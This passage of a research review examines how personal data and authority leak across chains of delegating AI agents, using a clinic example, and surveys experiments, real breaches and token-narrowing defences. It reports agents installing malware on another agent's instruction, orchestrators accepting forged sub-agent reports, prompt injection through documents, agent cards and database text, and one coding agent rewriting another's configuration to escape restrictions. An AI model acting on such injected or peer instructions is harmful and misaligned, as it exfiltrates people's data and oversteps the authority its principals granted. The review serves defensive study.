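Liu and colleagues recommend sparse or hierarchical layouts, but their figures for individual positions suggest that layout matters mainly because it determines the distance between attacker and target. In the positions they list for six Llama agents, an attacker next to the target recovered 22% to 31% of the details in every layout, and one two steps away recovered 7% to 16%. When the target was at the end of a chain, the rates at one to five steps were 21.8%, 13.5%, 6.4%, 3.5% and 1.3%. Each extra step roughly halved the leak, much as it did when Ogundoyin and Ikram's honest agents exchanged messages on AutoGen.

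This is some comfort to A, whose own memory is two steps from C, but not to B, which is next to it.

Smaller differences in the table may be noise. When all the agents are connected, every position is equivalent, but Llama's results for the three listed positions ranged from 22.4% to 27.6%. The ranking also doesn't hold for GPT-4o-mini, which leaked most in the tree with six agents and in the circle with four. The model mattered more than the layout, since GPT-4o's worst average was less than half of DeepSeek's best.

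Even so, GPT-4o's low rates may make it look safer than it is. The test counts personal data as leaked only if the attacker writes it out, but a real attacker could save the messages it receives. The attacker in the test is a language model, which may decline to repeat the data. In pilot runs, models often refused when openly instructed to steal it.

Most leaks occurred in the first three or four rounds, so cutting off long conversations would prevent few of them. With Llama, dates, times and places leaked most often, names rarely, and identifiers such as social security and credit card numbers almost never.

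### Obeying another agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether an agent would carry out a harmful request. They gave 18 models access to a computer's command line and tried to make each one install malware. The request came from the user, from hidden text in a document that the agent retrieved, or from another agent that had read such a document. The study dates from July 2025, and these are the results in its latest version:

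| Source of the request | Models that ran the malware |
|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Llama 4 refused instructions from the user and from the document, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused only those from the document. All three followed instructions from the other agent. Only Llama 4 therefore supports the finding that models do for a peer what they refuse to do for a user, because the other 17 models also obeyed the user.

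Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once across six versions of the request, with up to three runs of each. This method can make a rare failure look like a certainty. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but attackers still got it to perform 13 of the 37 forbidden behaviours at least once. The peer result is stronger than this might suggest, because one version of the request worked on all 18 models when it came from another agent, whereas the best version in a document worked on 78%.

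The study attributes this to an implicit trust in other agents, but the conditions differed in other ways. The user's request and the document both contained manipulative text, which may have made some models more likely to refuse. The other agent passed on only the command, to an agent whose sole job was to carry out such commands. In a follow-up with three of the models, the tools an agent had also mattered, at least as much as the source of the request. When the agents had only a simple network-testing tool, all three models still carried out the attack when it came from the user's request or the document, but none did when it came from another agent. With a more flexible tool, all three carried it out for another agent.

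The study recorded only whether agents obeyed the request and ran the malware. It did not measure data loss, although malware can steal files. The request went from the delegating agent to the agent receiving the work, so at the clinic the result applies to a compromised B giving orders to C.

### Tests on 2026 models

Nobody seems to have repeated that experiment on 2026 models. In the closest tests, the deception runs in the opposite direction, from a lower agent to an orchestrator, the agent that divides a job and delegates the parts.

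Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, used two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, to answer 180 questions about fictional events from a set of files. The files included forged records with two visible flaws: each was dated before the record it claimed to correct, and each lacked a reference number that the genuine records had. The orchestrator either read the files itself or had to rely on a sub-agent's report:

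| Tool and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker sub-agent reports | Equally strong sub-agent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 of 180 wrong | 20 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries together | 1 of 180 | 75 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 1 of 180 |

The strong models were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the weaker ones were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Delegation alone did little harm, since an equally strong sub-agent made almost no difference. A weaker sub-agent often left out the warning signs. Opus 5 mentioned the combined forgeries' missing provenance every time it opened them itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180 cases.

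Wang and Mannby conclude, as Bellovin did about trust networks, that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent, but their results don't fit this rule perfectly. The combined forgeries misled Haiku 136 times when it worked alone, so the orchestrator above it prevented nearly half of those errors. With a simple correction notice, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the wrong answer 172 times out of 180 even without a weaker agent involved. A weak sub-agent does the most damage when the stronger model would have caught the forgery.

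The models resisted explicit instructions planted in the files wherever Wang and Mannby tried them, but false information that contained no instructions did mislead them. This test measures wrong answers, not leaks, but a wrong answer could lead to a leak. For example, C might report that the patient has agreed to share their diagnosis with the vendor, and B might accept this as a fact about the patient.

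The relationship between the agents also mattered. Orchestrators accepted a false report 85% of the time when it came back as a sub-agent's result and 46% of the time when an identically worded report came as a message from a peer. So orchestrators were more likely to accept a report they had asked for, like the delivery report B requests.

An orchestrator may still follow a hostile agent's advice after another agent contradicts it. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), orchestrators could choose from four sub-agents, one of which had a risky private goal. When another sub-agent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice 72.0% of the time on average across 16 systems. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 48.6% on one framework and 55.4% on another. These percentages cover only the runs in which a contradiction appeared. Out of 27,826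 valid runs, the paper lists 760 in which the risky agent kept control after being contradicted.

They also changed how each sub-agent was described to the orchestrator. The orchestrator obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when labels truthfully showed whether a sub-agent's model came from the same family as its own, and in 74.6% when those labels were reversed. An agent card is also a description of this kind, written by its publisher.

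### Instructions up, data down

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) combined the two directions in one attack. An orchestrator managed a database agent and an email agent. The database had a public table and a private one with employees' social security numbers, which the database agent could open only for privileged users. The attacker was not privileged but could add text to the public table. When a privileged user later asked an ordinary question, the database agent read that text, fetched the private numbers and got the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker.

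The access control worked exactly as its designers intended, but the database agent became a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

Across three database sizes and two levels of attacker knowledge, the attack succeeded about once every 4 to 9 questions with GPT-4.1-mini, 9 to 20 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 17 to 56 with GPT-4.1. With o4-mini, it succeeded in only one of the six set-ups, about once every 500 questions. It never succeeded with Claude Sonnet 4. But when Naik and colleagues removed the email agent and had the attacker try to get the numbers copied into the public table, the attack succeeded with Claude Sonnet 4 about once every 78 to 500 questions.

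Here too, the lower agents mattered most. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini below it, the attack worked once every 6 to 16 questions. With the models swapped, it worked at most once in 84 questions, and usually not at all. Naik and colleagues explain that GPT-4.1-mini, as the lower agent, paraphrased the malicious text, so the parts that would have alerted the orchestrator never reached it.

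Even a success rate of one in 500 questions could expose the data of a 100-person company within five days, according to the study's calculation. This assumes that the attacker has already got the text into the database, a step the study deliberately leaves out.

### Hostile and honest agents compared

The figures don't clearly show that leak rates are much higher with a hostile agent. In MAMA, an attacker next to a Llama 3.1 agent recovered about a quarter of the personal details that agent held. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's test, which had no attacker, Llama 3.3 let the private field reach an added agent in 21% to 24% of scenarios. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of details, the second is a share of scenarios, and the models differ. AgentLeak ran scenarios with and without attacks on the same system and found almost no difference in leak rates.

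A hostile agent seems to change which data leaks. In Gupta and colleagues' test, which had no attacker, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked irrelevant personal facts. In ConVerse, a hostile service agent got irrelevant details from Claude Sonnet 4 in more than half of its attempts. This comparison is only suggestive, because GPT-5.6 Sol is newer and may be the better model. But Ogundoyin and Ikram's agents also disclosed far more when another agent asked them to confirm a value. So B might leave the home address out of a reminder request and then send it if C asked for it and gave a plausible reason.

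These experiments can show that an attack is possible and help identify what makes it easier, but their success rates are harder to apply to a real clinic. Lupinacci and colleagues deliberately gave their agents only minimal security instructions, and a careful company would give more. But most of the attacks followed a fixed script, while a real attacker could keep adjusting the wording until something worked. The researchers could also read every message and check every outcome, whereas the clinic would see C's questions but not what C did with the answers. Reid and colleagues note that a chain of separate companies can fail in ways that no single organisation's controls can reach.

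Every run also included an attack, so the results measure the chance of harm once an agent is hostile, not the chance that an agent is hostile. Suppose one vendor in 1,000 were hostile and obtained the diagnosis from 60% of its patients. Across all vendors, attackers would obtain the diagnoses of 0.06% of patients. If honest agents sent the diagnosis unnecessarily in 10% of bookings, far more patients would have their diagnosis on a vendor's servers, though most of those vendors would have no wish to misuse it. Both figures for the hostile vendor are made up. An experiment could improve the 60% estimate, but estimating the share of vendors that are hostile would require evidence from real systems.

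## Cases and measurements from deployed systems

Deployed systems don't yet provide that estimate, but they show how data has leaked in practice. The evidence comes in three grades: companies have confirmed some losses of real data, security researchers have demonstrated attacks on commercial products, and academics have measured what deployed apps and tools collect or could leak.

### Confirmed losses

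In the confirmed cases, A, B and C are people and companies rather than individual agents, though B or C usually sells an AI product. A thief was involved every time, but the thieves got in at different points:

| Case | A | B | C | How the thief got the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Companies using Drift | Drift | None | Used tokens stolen from B |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | OpenAI's API users | OpenAI | Mixpanel | Copied data that C held |
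| Klue, June 2026 | Companies using Klue | Klue | None | Used tokens stolen from B |
| Notion, autumn 2026 | Users of Notion AI | Notion | Fireworks AI | Copied data that C held |
| Cursor, autumn 2026 | Users of Cursor's coding agent | Cursor | Fireworks AI | Used C's key to B's storage |
| Uber, October 2026 | Drivers | Uber | Fireworks AI | Used C's credentials for B's storage |

#### Tokens stolen from a chat agent

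Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its customers connected it to their other systems with OAuth tokens, which let one program use an account on another without a password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an intruder used stolen Drift tokens between 8 and 18 August 2025 to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, which hold customer records. The intruder took support cases, user details and sales records, then searched them for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

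On 20 August, Drift's owner, Salesloft, worked with Salesforce to revoke all of Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues added that the theft included tokens for Drift's other connections. The intruder had used some of those tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and could reach only accounts specifically connected to Drift.

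The break-in had started months earlier. According to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, the intruder had access to Salesloft's code repositories as early as March and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. Salesloft took Drift offline but had not yet explained how the intruder got into either system.

The intruder in this case used stolen credentials and didn't have to fool the chat agent. Drift hadn't delegated anything to anyone. At the clinic, the equivalent would be an intruder with B's login to the record system.

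Much the same thing happened to Klue, a market-intelligence company. Klue noticed unauthorised activity on 12 June 2026 and later confirmed that an intruder had reached customers' data in Salesforce and other sales platforms (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*). At least five of the affected customers were cybersecurity firms, according to *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026). These firms assess suppliers professionally and were still exposed through one of their own, so a patient's assistant is unlikely to do better by inspecting an agent card.

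#### One supplier, three sets of victims

Fireworks AI runs AI models for other companies. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), Fireworks at first reported that the intruder had reached keys and tokens that some customers stored with it, but that it had no evidence of access to their datasets. By 9 November, it had found that the intruder had also reached datasets for a limited set of accounts. There had also been a second break-in, on 24 October, through a cloud company that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines. That company was a fourth link in the chain, and the customers of Fireworks' customers had even less reason to know about it than about Fireworks.

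Notion, Cursor and Uber each attribute a loss to Fireworks, though David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three losses.

Notion's case is the closest to the clinic's. People typed questions to Notion AI, the assistant in Notion's workspace software, and Notion passed transcripts of some chats to Fireworks. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) explains that Fireworks was classifying the chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. So C (Fireworks) received the transcripts for a different purpose than the user had in mind when typing.

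The incident affected fewer than 1% of workspaces. In the vast majority of these, the transcripts did not show who wrote them or which workspace they came from, and they left out the results of the assistant's tool calls. Those omissions would have helped protect a user who asked for a better opening paragraph, but a user who typed their own name and diagnosis could still be identified. Some users had evidently shared credentials as well, since Notion later reported that the data included API keys for other services (Gonzales, 2026, *Notion Breach Fallout*).

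Fireworks should no longer have had the transcripts when they were stolen. It had promised Notion by contract that it would keep no data, and Notion learned only during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*. Notion (B) had set proper terms for Fireworks (C) but couldn't see that Fireworks was breaking them. Notion disconnected from Fireworks on 3 November and deleted its data there the next day, but this didn't affect the copies the thieves already had. Notion has also switched off Insights and no longer runs open-weight models through Fireworks. The loss required both the onward delegation that put the chats on Fireworks' servers and the break-in there.

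Cursor, which makes a coding agent, had given Fireworks (C) a key to a read-only store of traces, or records of the agent's sessions, instead of a copy. The traces came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, and Cursor was permitted to train models on them. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that an attacker obtained the key and copied the traces. Fewer than 0.05% of users had traces in the store, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had working credentials in them.

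Most of the damage came from those few credentials, which gave the attacker access to business tools that Cursor used and, through them, to archived source code, support emails and more credentials. On 29 October, the attacker used one of these to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

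The key that Cursor gave Fireworks was suitably limited to reading. But a transcript can contain passwords, and anyone who can read a password can use it to do much more than read. The Drift intruder searched support cases because they too can contain passwords. If a patient pasted their password for the clinic's website into a chat with A, and each agent passed on the whole conversation, anyone who read C's copy could log in as the patient.

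Afterwards, Cursor moved all its model traffic off Fireworks and ended Fireworks' access to every shared dataset. It also expanded its scans for stray passwords and keys and, when possible, restricted where suppliers' credentials work.

An attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts never fired. The loss could have happened without an agent. According to David's timeline, Fireworks noticed the misuse on 6 October, the attacker opened Uber's data on 7 October, and Uber heard about it and cut the connection on 9 October. A warning to Uber on 6 October might have prevented the loss.

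The Mixpanel case shows how sharing less data limits the harm from a leak. Mixpanel provided web analytics for OpenAI's developer site, and in November 2025 an attacker exported a dataset from its systems. OpenAI reports that the dataset contained limited identifying information about some users, but no chats, passwords or payment details. No agent was involved, but the attacker could again get the data because it had been shared onward.

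Fireworks and Mixpanel were victims of break-ins, not hostile vendors, so A has to consider the chance that an honest C will lose its data as well as the chance that C is dishonest. The example of one hostile vendor in 1,000 left out break-ins.

### Demonstrations on commercial products

None of the thieves in those cases got the data by manipulating one agent into misusing another, but security researchers have shown that this is possible with products already on sale.

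ServiceNow sells workplace software whose AI agents can find one another and share work. AppOmni, a security company, found that a prompt injection could exploit this to carry out unauthorised actions, even with ServiceNow's protection features turned on. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, an agent with few privileges could recruit one with more and get it to send out sensitive data. Onward delegation is part of the cause here, because the agent misled by the injection couldn't have reached the data by itself. The risk depends partly on how a company configures the product, including a default that groups agents into teams. AppOmni recommends supervising the agents and keeping their duties separate.

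Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a malicious agent could covertly insert harmful instructions into an ongoing A2A conversation with another agent (Underhill, 2025, *When AI Agents Go Rogue*). A poisoned document can't change once an agent has opened it, but a rogue agent can adapt its approach and build up false trust over several exchanges. Unit 42 stresses that it found no flaw in A2A itself, and that the technique would work against any protocol that remembers earlier turns. Delegation opened the conversation, but the harm came from the hostile agent. Unit 42's proposed remedies include human approval for critical actions and signed agent cards. A signature would expose an impostor, but not a genuine vendor's agent that an attacker had taken over.

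C may not need a conversation to influence B. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrated that a malicious agent can mislead a delegating agent by putting instructions in its own card, if the delegating agent's software places the card's text directly in the model's context. At the clinic, this could happen while B was still deciding whether to use C.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack route that involves no delegation. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, shows that one compromised coding agent can rewrite another's configuration to help it escape its restrictions. Willison (2025) gives the example of GitHub Copilot and Claude Code on the same computer, and notes that sensibly designed agents can no longer change their own settings. That precaution fails if another agent can change them. The two agents need only share a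 workspace, so the attack might not appear even in a log of every task and message that passed between them.

Capstone Technologies Group's *GTG-1002 Abuses Claude Code While EchoLeak Hits Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes EchoLeak as a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click on anything. EchoLeak is good evidence that prompt injection can threaten a widely used product, but it misled a single assistant and didn't involve an agent B delegating to an agent C.

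### What deployed apps share

Breaches and demonstrations say little about where data goes on an ordinary day. Studies of app ecosystems come closer.

OpenAI lets outside developers publish custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, which can use web services through connections called Actions. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) found that most Actions in GPTs came from third parties and that these collected extensive data, including personal information. One advertising service, AdIntelli, appeared in 3.50% of the GPTs with Actions. Analytics services collected data related to users' conversations.

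In these cases, the user is A, the GPT is B and the advertising service is C. A user who picks a GPT for recipes has chosen B but may not know about C. In most instances the developer had built in the connection to C, so this is onward sharing by design, with no theft or tricked agent. Of the cases on record, it is the closest to a clinic that routinely sends the whole booking to its vendor.

The study also found two Actions that could load other third-party Actions while running, so even the GPT's developer might not know who received the data. These are only two cases, and the finding doesn't show whether either Action actually did this. The data is also from 2024, which is old for this market.

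*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) examined the code of 10,655 MCP servers for paths by which private data could reach somewhere observable from outside, such as a server's replies, its logs or an outbound connection. It found such paths in 1,317 servers, which is 12.4% of the total and 19.8% of those that contained privacy-related information. These percentages imply that well over half of all the servers contained such information.

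A path in the code means that data could leak, but some of these paths end in a log that no outsider may ever open. Each server also counts equally, regardless of how many users it has. The method can't detect an agent that puts a diagnosis into a calendar search, because the server's code may be sound. The actual rate of leaks could therefore be lower or higher than 12.4%.

### What selective reporting hides

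Early reports of a breach tend to understate it. In its first alert about Drift, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the app but gave no indication that anyone had already stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Salesloft also wrongly told customers that the theft affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Fireworks first told Notion that the intruders had reached a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Four days later, it warned that they might have reached customers' data too. Investigators find things gradually, so early understatement needn't be dishonest, and the figures for autumn 2026 could still rise.

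The percentages are also hard to interpret without totals. For a service with ten million users, Cursor's 0.05% would be 5,000 people. Victim counts omit companies that had to act without knowing whether they were victims. After the hosting company Vercel reported unauthorised access in April 2026, AI Stats said in its *Security Notice* (2026) that it had replaced its internal credentials, and it advised customers to replace theirs, although it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data.

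Demonstrations have the opposite bias, because researchers publish the attacks that work. Some also have a product to sell. AppOmni, for example, recommends its own monitoring product alongside its other advice. The findings may still be correct, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them without a record of failed attempts.

The most serious gap in the public record is cases where honest agents share too much, which was the most common failure in the laboratory. A company that finds an intruder investigates and may have to notify the authorities, as Uber did. If B sends C a diagnosis and C's staff never look at it, there is no intruder to find, and B may not realise that anything went wrong. Such cases could be very common and still be almost absent from the record. It took a theft for Notion to discover that Fireworks was keeping its data. The clinic could likewise send diagnoses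 to its vendor for years without realising it, until a thief took them and the vendor had to list what was stolen.

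## Protocols that limit the authority passed down a chain

In four of the six confirmed thefts, the intruder used a token or key that a company had issued for legitimate work. If the clinic gives the vendor's agent, C, access to its records, somebody may steal C's credential too. The harm would depend on what the credential opens, who can use it and how long it lasts. The general rule, called attenuation, is that each handover may narrow the authority passed on but never widen it. Tallam's requirements include this rule, and cryptography can enforce it.

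### Tokens that only get narrower

A macaroon is a capability token that any holder can restrict further without contacting its issuer. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents it as a safer version of the web cookie, which works for anyone who has a copy. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions and a signature that covers both.

The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a piece of text to give a short string. Only someone who has the key can compute the string for a given text, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the key. In a macaroon, each signature serves as the key for the next one.

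Suppose the clinic's record system has a secret key, K, and issues the clinic's agent, B, a token for one patient's record. B adds two restrictions before passing the token to C:

| Added by | Text | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Record system | "token 88" | S₀ = HMAC(K, "token 88") |
| Record system | "patient 4417 only" | S₁ = HMAC(S₀, "patient 4417 only") |
| B | "name, phone and time only" | S₂ = HMAC(S₁, "name, phone and time only") |
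| B | "until Tuesday 10:30" | S₃ = HMAC(S₂, "until Tuesday 10:30") |

C receives the four pieces of text and S₃, but none of the earlier signatures. When C requests the phone number, the record system starts from K, repeats the four calculations and compares the result with S₃. If they match, it checks that the request meets every restriction.

C can add its own restriction. To let a subcontractor see only the phone number, C computes S₄ = HMAC(S₃, "phone only") and passes on S₄ instead of S₃.

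But C can't remove a restriction. If it deleted "name, phone and time only", the record system would check for the signature HMAC(S₁, "until Tuesday 10:30"). C can't compute that without S₁, and to get S₁ from S₃ it would have to run HMAC backwards twice. Adding "all fields" to the list wouldn't help either, because every restriction has to hold.

This protection depends on B adding restrictions, which macaroons make easy but don't require. If B passes on its own token with S₁, perhaps because a developer saw no reason to restrict it, C can read the patient's whole record.

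A restriction can also require proof from another service, which would help when a patient withdraws consent. For example, B could require the clinic's consent service to confirm that the patient still wants reminders. B creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the restriction, one that the consent service can decrypt and one that the record system can. Before making a request, C asks the consent service for confirmation. If the patient still agrees, the service signs a short-lived proof with the new key, and the record system checks the proof with its copy of the key. If each proof lasts one minute, C loses access within a minute of the patient withdrawing consent.

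The restrictions can leak information, because whoever holds the token can read the ordinary ones. B should therefore write "appointment 906" in a restriction rather than "epilepsy review".

### A record of who acts for whom

MCP's authorization rules use OAuth, the standard behind the tokens in the Drift theft. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends OAuth so that a program can trade one token for another. In the clinic's case, B calls C with a token, and C sends that token to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens. The server returns a new token that C can use with the clinic's record system. The new token may grant less access than the old one, but the standard lets the server decide whether it does.

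The new token can also carry a record of the delegation. It lists the patient as the person whose rights are in use and C as the current actor. C's entry contains one for B, the previous actor, and each further delegation adds another layer. With impersonation, the alternative, the token lists only the patient, so the record system can't detect that an agent is using it.

Under the standard, this history is for information only. The record system must base its decision on the token's main contents and the current actor, and ignore everyone earlier in the chain. If the clinic learned that an attacker had taken over an earlier agent, it would therefore need to have the authorization server stop issuing tokens. An optional field that names who may act on the patient's behalf can help the server decide whether to issue one.

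Unless a recipient has separately signed evidence of the earlier steps, it also has to trust the latest issuer to have preserved the chain faithfully (McGuinness, *OAuth Actor Receipts*). *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating a chain over several exchanges. Both are drafts that propose remedies.

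Some of the versions Prasad and colleagues propose disclose only part of the chain, which could matter a great deal to a patient. If the clinic is called "Northside Epilepsy Centre", every later service would see that name in a complete history, even if B had kept the diagnosis out of its message.

### Limits on holder, server, time and length

Narrowing determines what a token opens. A clinic can combine it with other limits:

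| Limit | How it works | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | With each request, the holder proves that it has a particular private key | Use by a thief who has also taken the key |
| One server | The token names the server it is for, and other servers reject it | Misuse at the named server |
| Expiry | The token stops working at a set time | Anything the holder does before then |
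| Revocation | The issuer cancels the token early | Use of other tokens already exchanged for it |
| Chain length | The issuer refuses to issue tokens beyond a set number of handovers | Handovers that need no token |

If Drift had used tokens bound to one holder, stolen copies would have been useless without the matching private keys. But the intruder took the tokens from inside Drift's cloud environment and might have found the keys there as well.

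The record system can revoke a macaroon by deleting its secret key, which also cancels every narrower token derived from it. Token Exchange, by contrast, creates no lasting link between the token traded in and the one issued. A company can build a system that passes revocations on, but the protocol doesn't do this automatically. If the patient withdraws permission and the clinic revokes B's token, C's may keep working until it expires. One sample token in the standard lasts a minute and another lasts an hour, so the choice of expiry time can matter more than the ability to revoke.

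Chain length is the hardest of these to limit. An agent can pass on an unchanged macaroon without leaving a trace, so nobody can count the handovers reliably. An authorization server handles each exchange and could refuse a third, but the record system can't enforce that limit by counting the previous actors, because the standard requires it to ignore them. If C pastes a phone number into a message to a subcontractor, the chain gets longer without anyone using a token.

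### What MCP and A2A require

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. For servers that use it, the specification requires each client to state which server a token is for, and each server to check that the token was meant for it. A server may not pass a client's token through to another service, so if B's calendar server needs the patient records, it has to get its own token.

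These rules are useful for one connection, but they don't require the next token to be narrower than the last, even though authorization in an MCP system may span several services and organizations (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). Many real servers also don't meet the rules. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools with no authentication. The survey also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

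A2A is stricter about who may call. Even its 2025 specification required an agent's server to authenticate every request. The stable version also requires an authorization check on every operation, as AGNTCY explains, and an agent can list, read or cancel only the tasks it has permission to see. However, each handover from B to C is a new request with B as the caller. C can confirm that the clinic's agent is calling, but nothing in the core protocol shows whether the patient agreed to what that agent is asking for.

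A, the patient's assistant, cannot learn through A2A that B uses C unless B chooses to disclose it, because the A2A specification lets agents keep their inner workings private. Even if A guessed which vendor the clinic uses and asked C for a list of its tasks, C should leave out the patient's reminder, because B created that task and A has no permission to see it. This rule stops strangers from looking up who has a medical appointment, but it also stops the patient's own assistant. OAuth's record of previous actors doesn't help A either, because it is passed towards the record system and not back to A.

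### A broker between agents and tools

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker completely controls an agent's model and ask what the agent can still do. They argue that in a well-governed system, even this agent can't exceed the authority that someone explicitly gave it. This is a sensible standard for a clinic, given how often injections succeeded in the experiments.

They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that acquires more permissions than its task needs, and a compromised sub-agent. They first built a deliberately ordinary system, in which every agent shares one broad credential and the model decides what to do with it. All four attacks succeeded, as they were bound to in a system with no outside checks. More informatively, they then examined the default settings of three agent frameworks and the MCP specification:

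| System | Method | Confused deputy | Stolen token | Extra permissions | Compromised sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
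| MCP, July 2026 | Read the specification | Not prevented | Partly prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |

MCP gets partial credit because each of its tokens works at only one server. The paper rates MCP twice against a longer list of requirements and gives different ratings for key rotation, revocation and audit, so I would not rely on its ratings for those three. Both times, it finds that MCP doesn't narrow authority at each handover.

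None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, and a developer can add one, so their failures are less damning than they look. But a developer would be wrong to assume that the framework already limits what a sub-agent can do. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

Their remedy is a broker, a program that sits between the agents and their tools. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new token that covers only the sub-task, expires soon and works only for the agent that receives it. The broker then checks every tool call against the token, without consulting a model, and adds the delegation chain to a log that shows any tampering. If someone revokes a token, the broker also rejects the tokens derived from it.

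The broker blocked all four threats. It also resisted 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens. However, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, which the paper reports as an assumption of the design. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which would be negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply.

Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 delegations in a made-up environment with 8,100 possible actions to measure how many of them a compromised sub-agent could perform. With the shared credential, it could perform all of them, but with the broker it could perform only those its task required, a mean of 1.5.

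These two numbers mostly reflect how the researchers set up the simulation. The first is the size of the environment and the second is the size of the tasks. The researchers themselves say the important result is that the sub-agent's reach no longer grows with the system. At a clinic with 10,000 patients and six fields for each, C could read three fields instead of 60,000, and could still read only three if the clinic doubled in size.

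The confused deputy attack is also "blocked" only in a limited sense. Like Hardy's capabilities, the broker would stop C from getting the full patient list through B, but C could still get the one diagnosis that B is entitled to read.

Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product based on the same principles, so they have a clear interest in finding that popular frameworks lack what their company sells. Their readings of the frameworks are specific enough for others to check, but the broker is harder to assess because they haven't released its code. The results come from that test program, about 160 lines of Python, and not from the product. They have yet to test the broker inside one of the frameworks or with a live model.

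### A trusted intermediary raises the limit

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, tested delegation over A2A itself in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*. They built a medical reimbursement chain with invented data, in which a client's request passes through a patient's agent and then a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. The insurer has to verify that the hospital sent the request and that the patient's side authorized its contents.

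The prototype has a separate mechanism for each. The sender of each request signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A separate record travels along the whole chain. It contains the delegation path, an expiry time, and a fingerprint of the authorized amount, beneficiary, treatment and action. An HMAC protects the record from changes, and every component that creates or checks the record uses the same HMAC key.

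The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks. These included impersonating a sender, changing the request, altering any of five authorized details, inserting an extra agent, and reusing an old request or authorization. Five of the attacks were repeated 100 times each, with the same result every time. This shows that the checks behave consistently, but it doesn't give a detection rate for untested attacks.

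In the attack that succeeded, the researchers expanded the permissions the patient's agent had passed to the hospital to include approving reimbursements. The path check confirmed that the right agents appeared in the right order but didn't compare their permissions, so it accepted the change. The researchers were testing one component in isolation. In the full system, an attacker would have needed the HMAC key to make the change unnoticed.

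In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent was dishonest and did have the key. It received an authorization for at most EUR 120, changed the figure to EUR 9,000, computed a new fingerprint and HMAC, and signed the request with its own private key. The request passed every check, and the insurer's agent accepted it.

HMAC worked as designed here. A valid HMAC shows that someone with the key produced the record, and the hospital had the key. With HMAC, anyone who can check a record can also forge one. Macaroons avoid this by keeping the key with the service that issued the token, so intermediaries hold just the latest signature. But then only that service can check the token, which wouldn't suit a chain where the hospital and the insurer both need to check the patient's authorization.

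#### What public-key signatures would change

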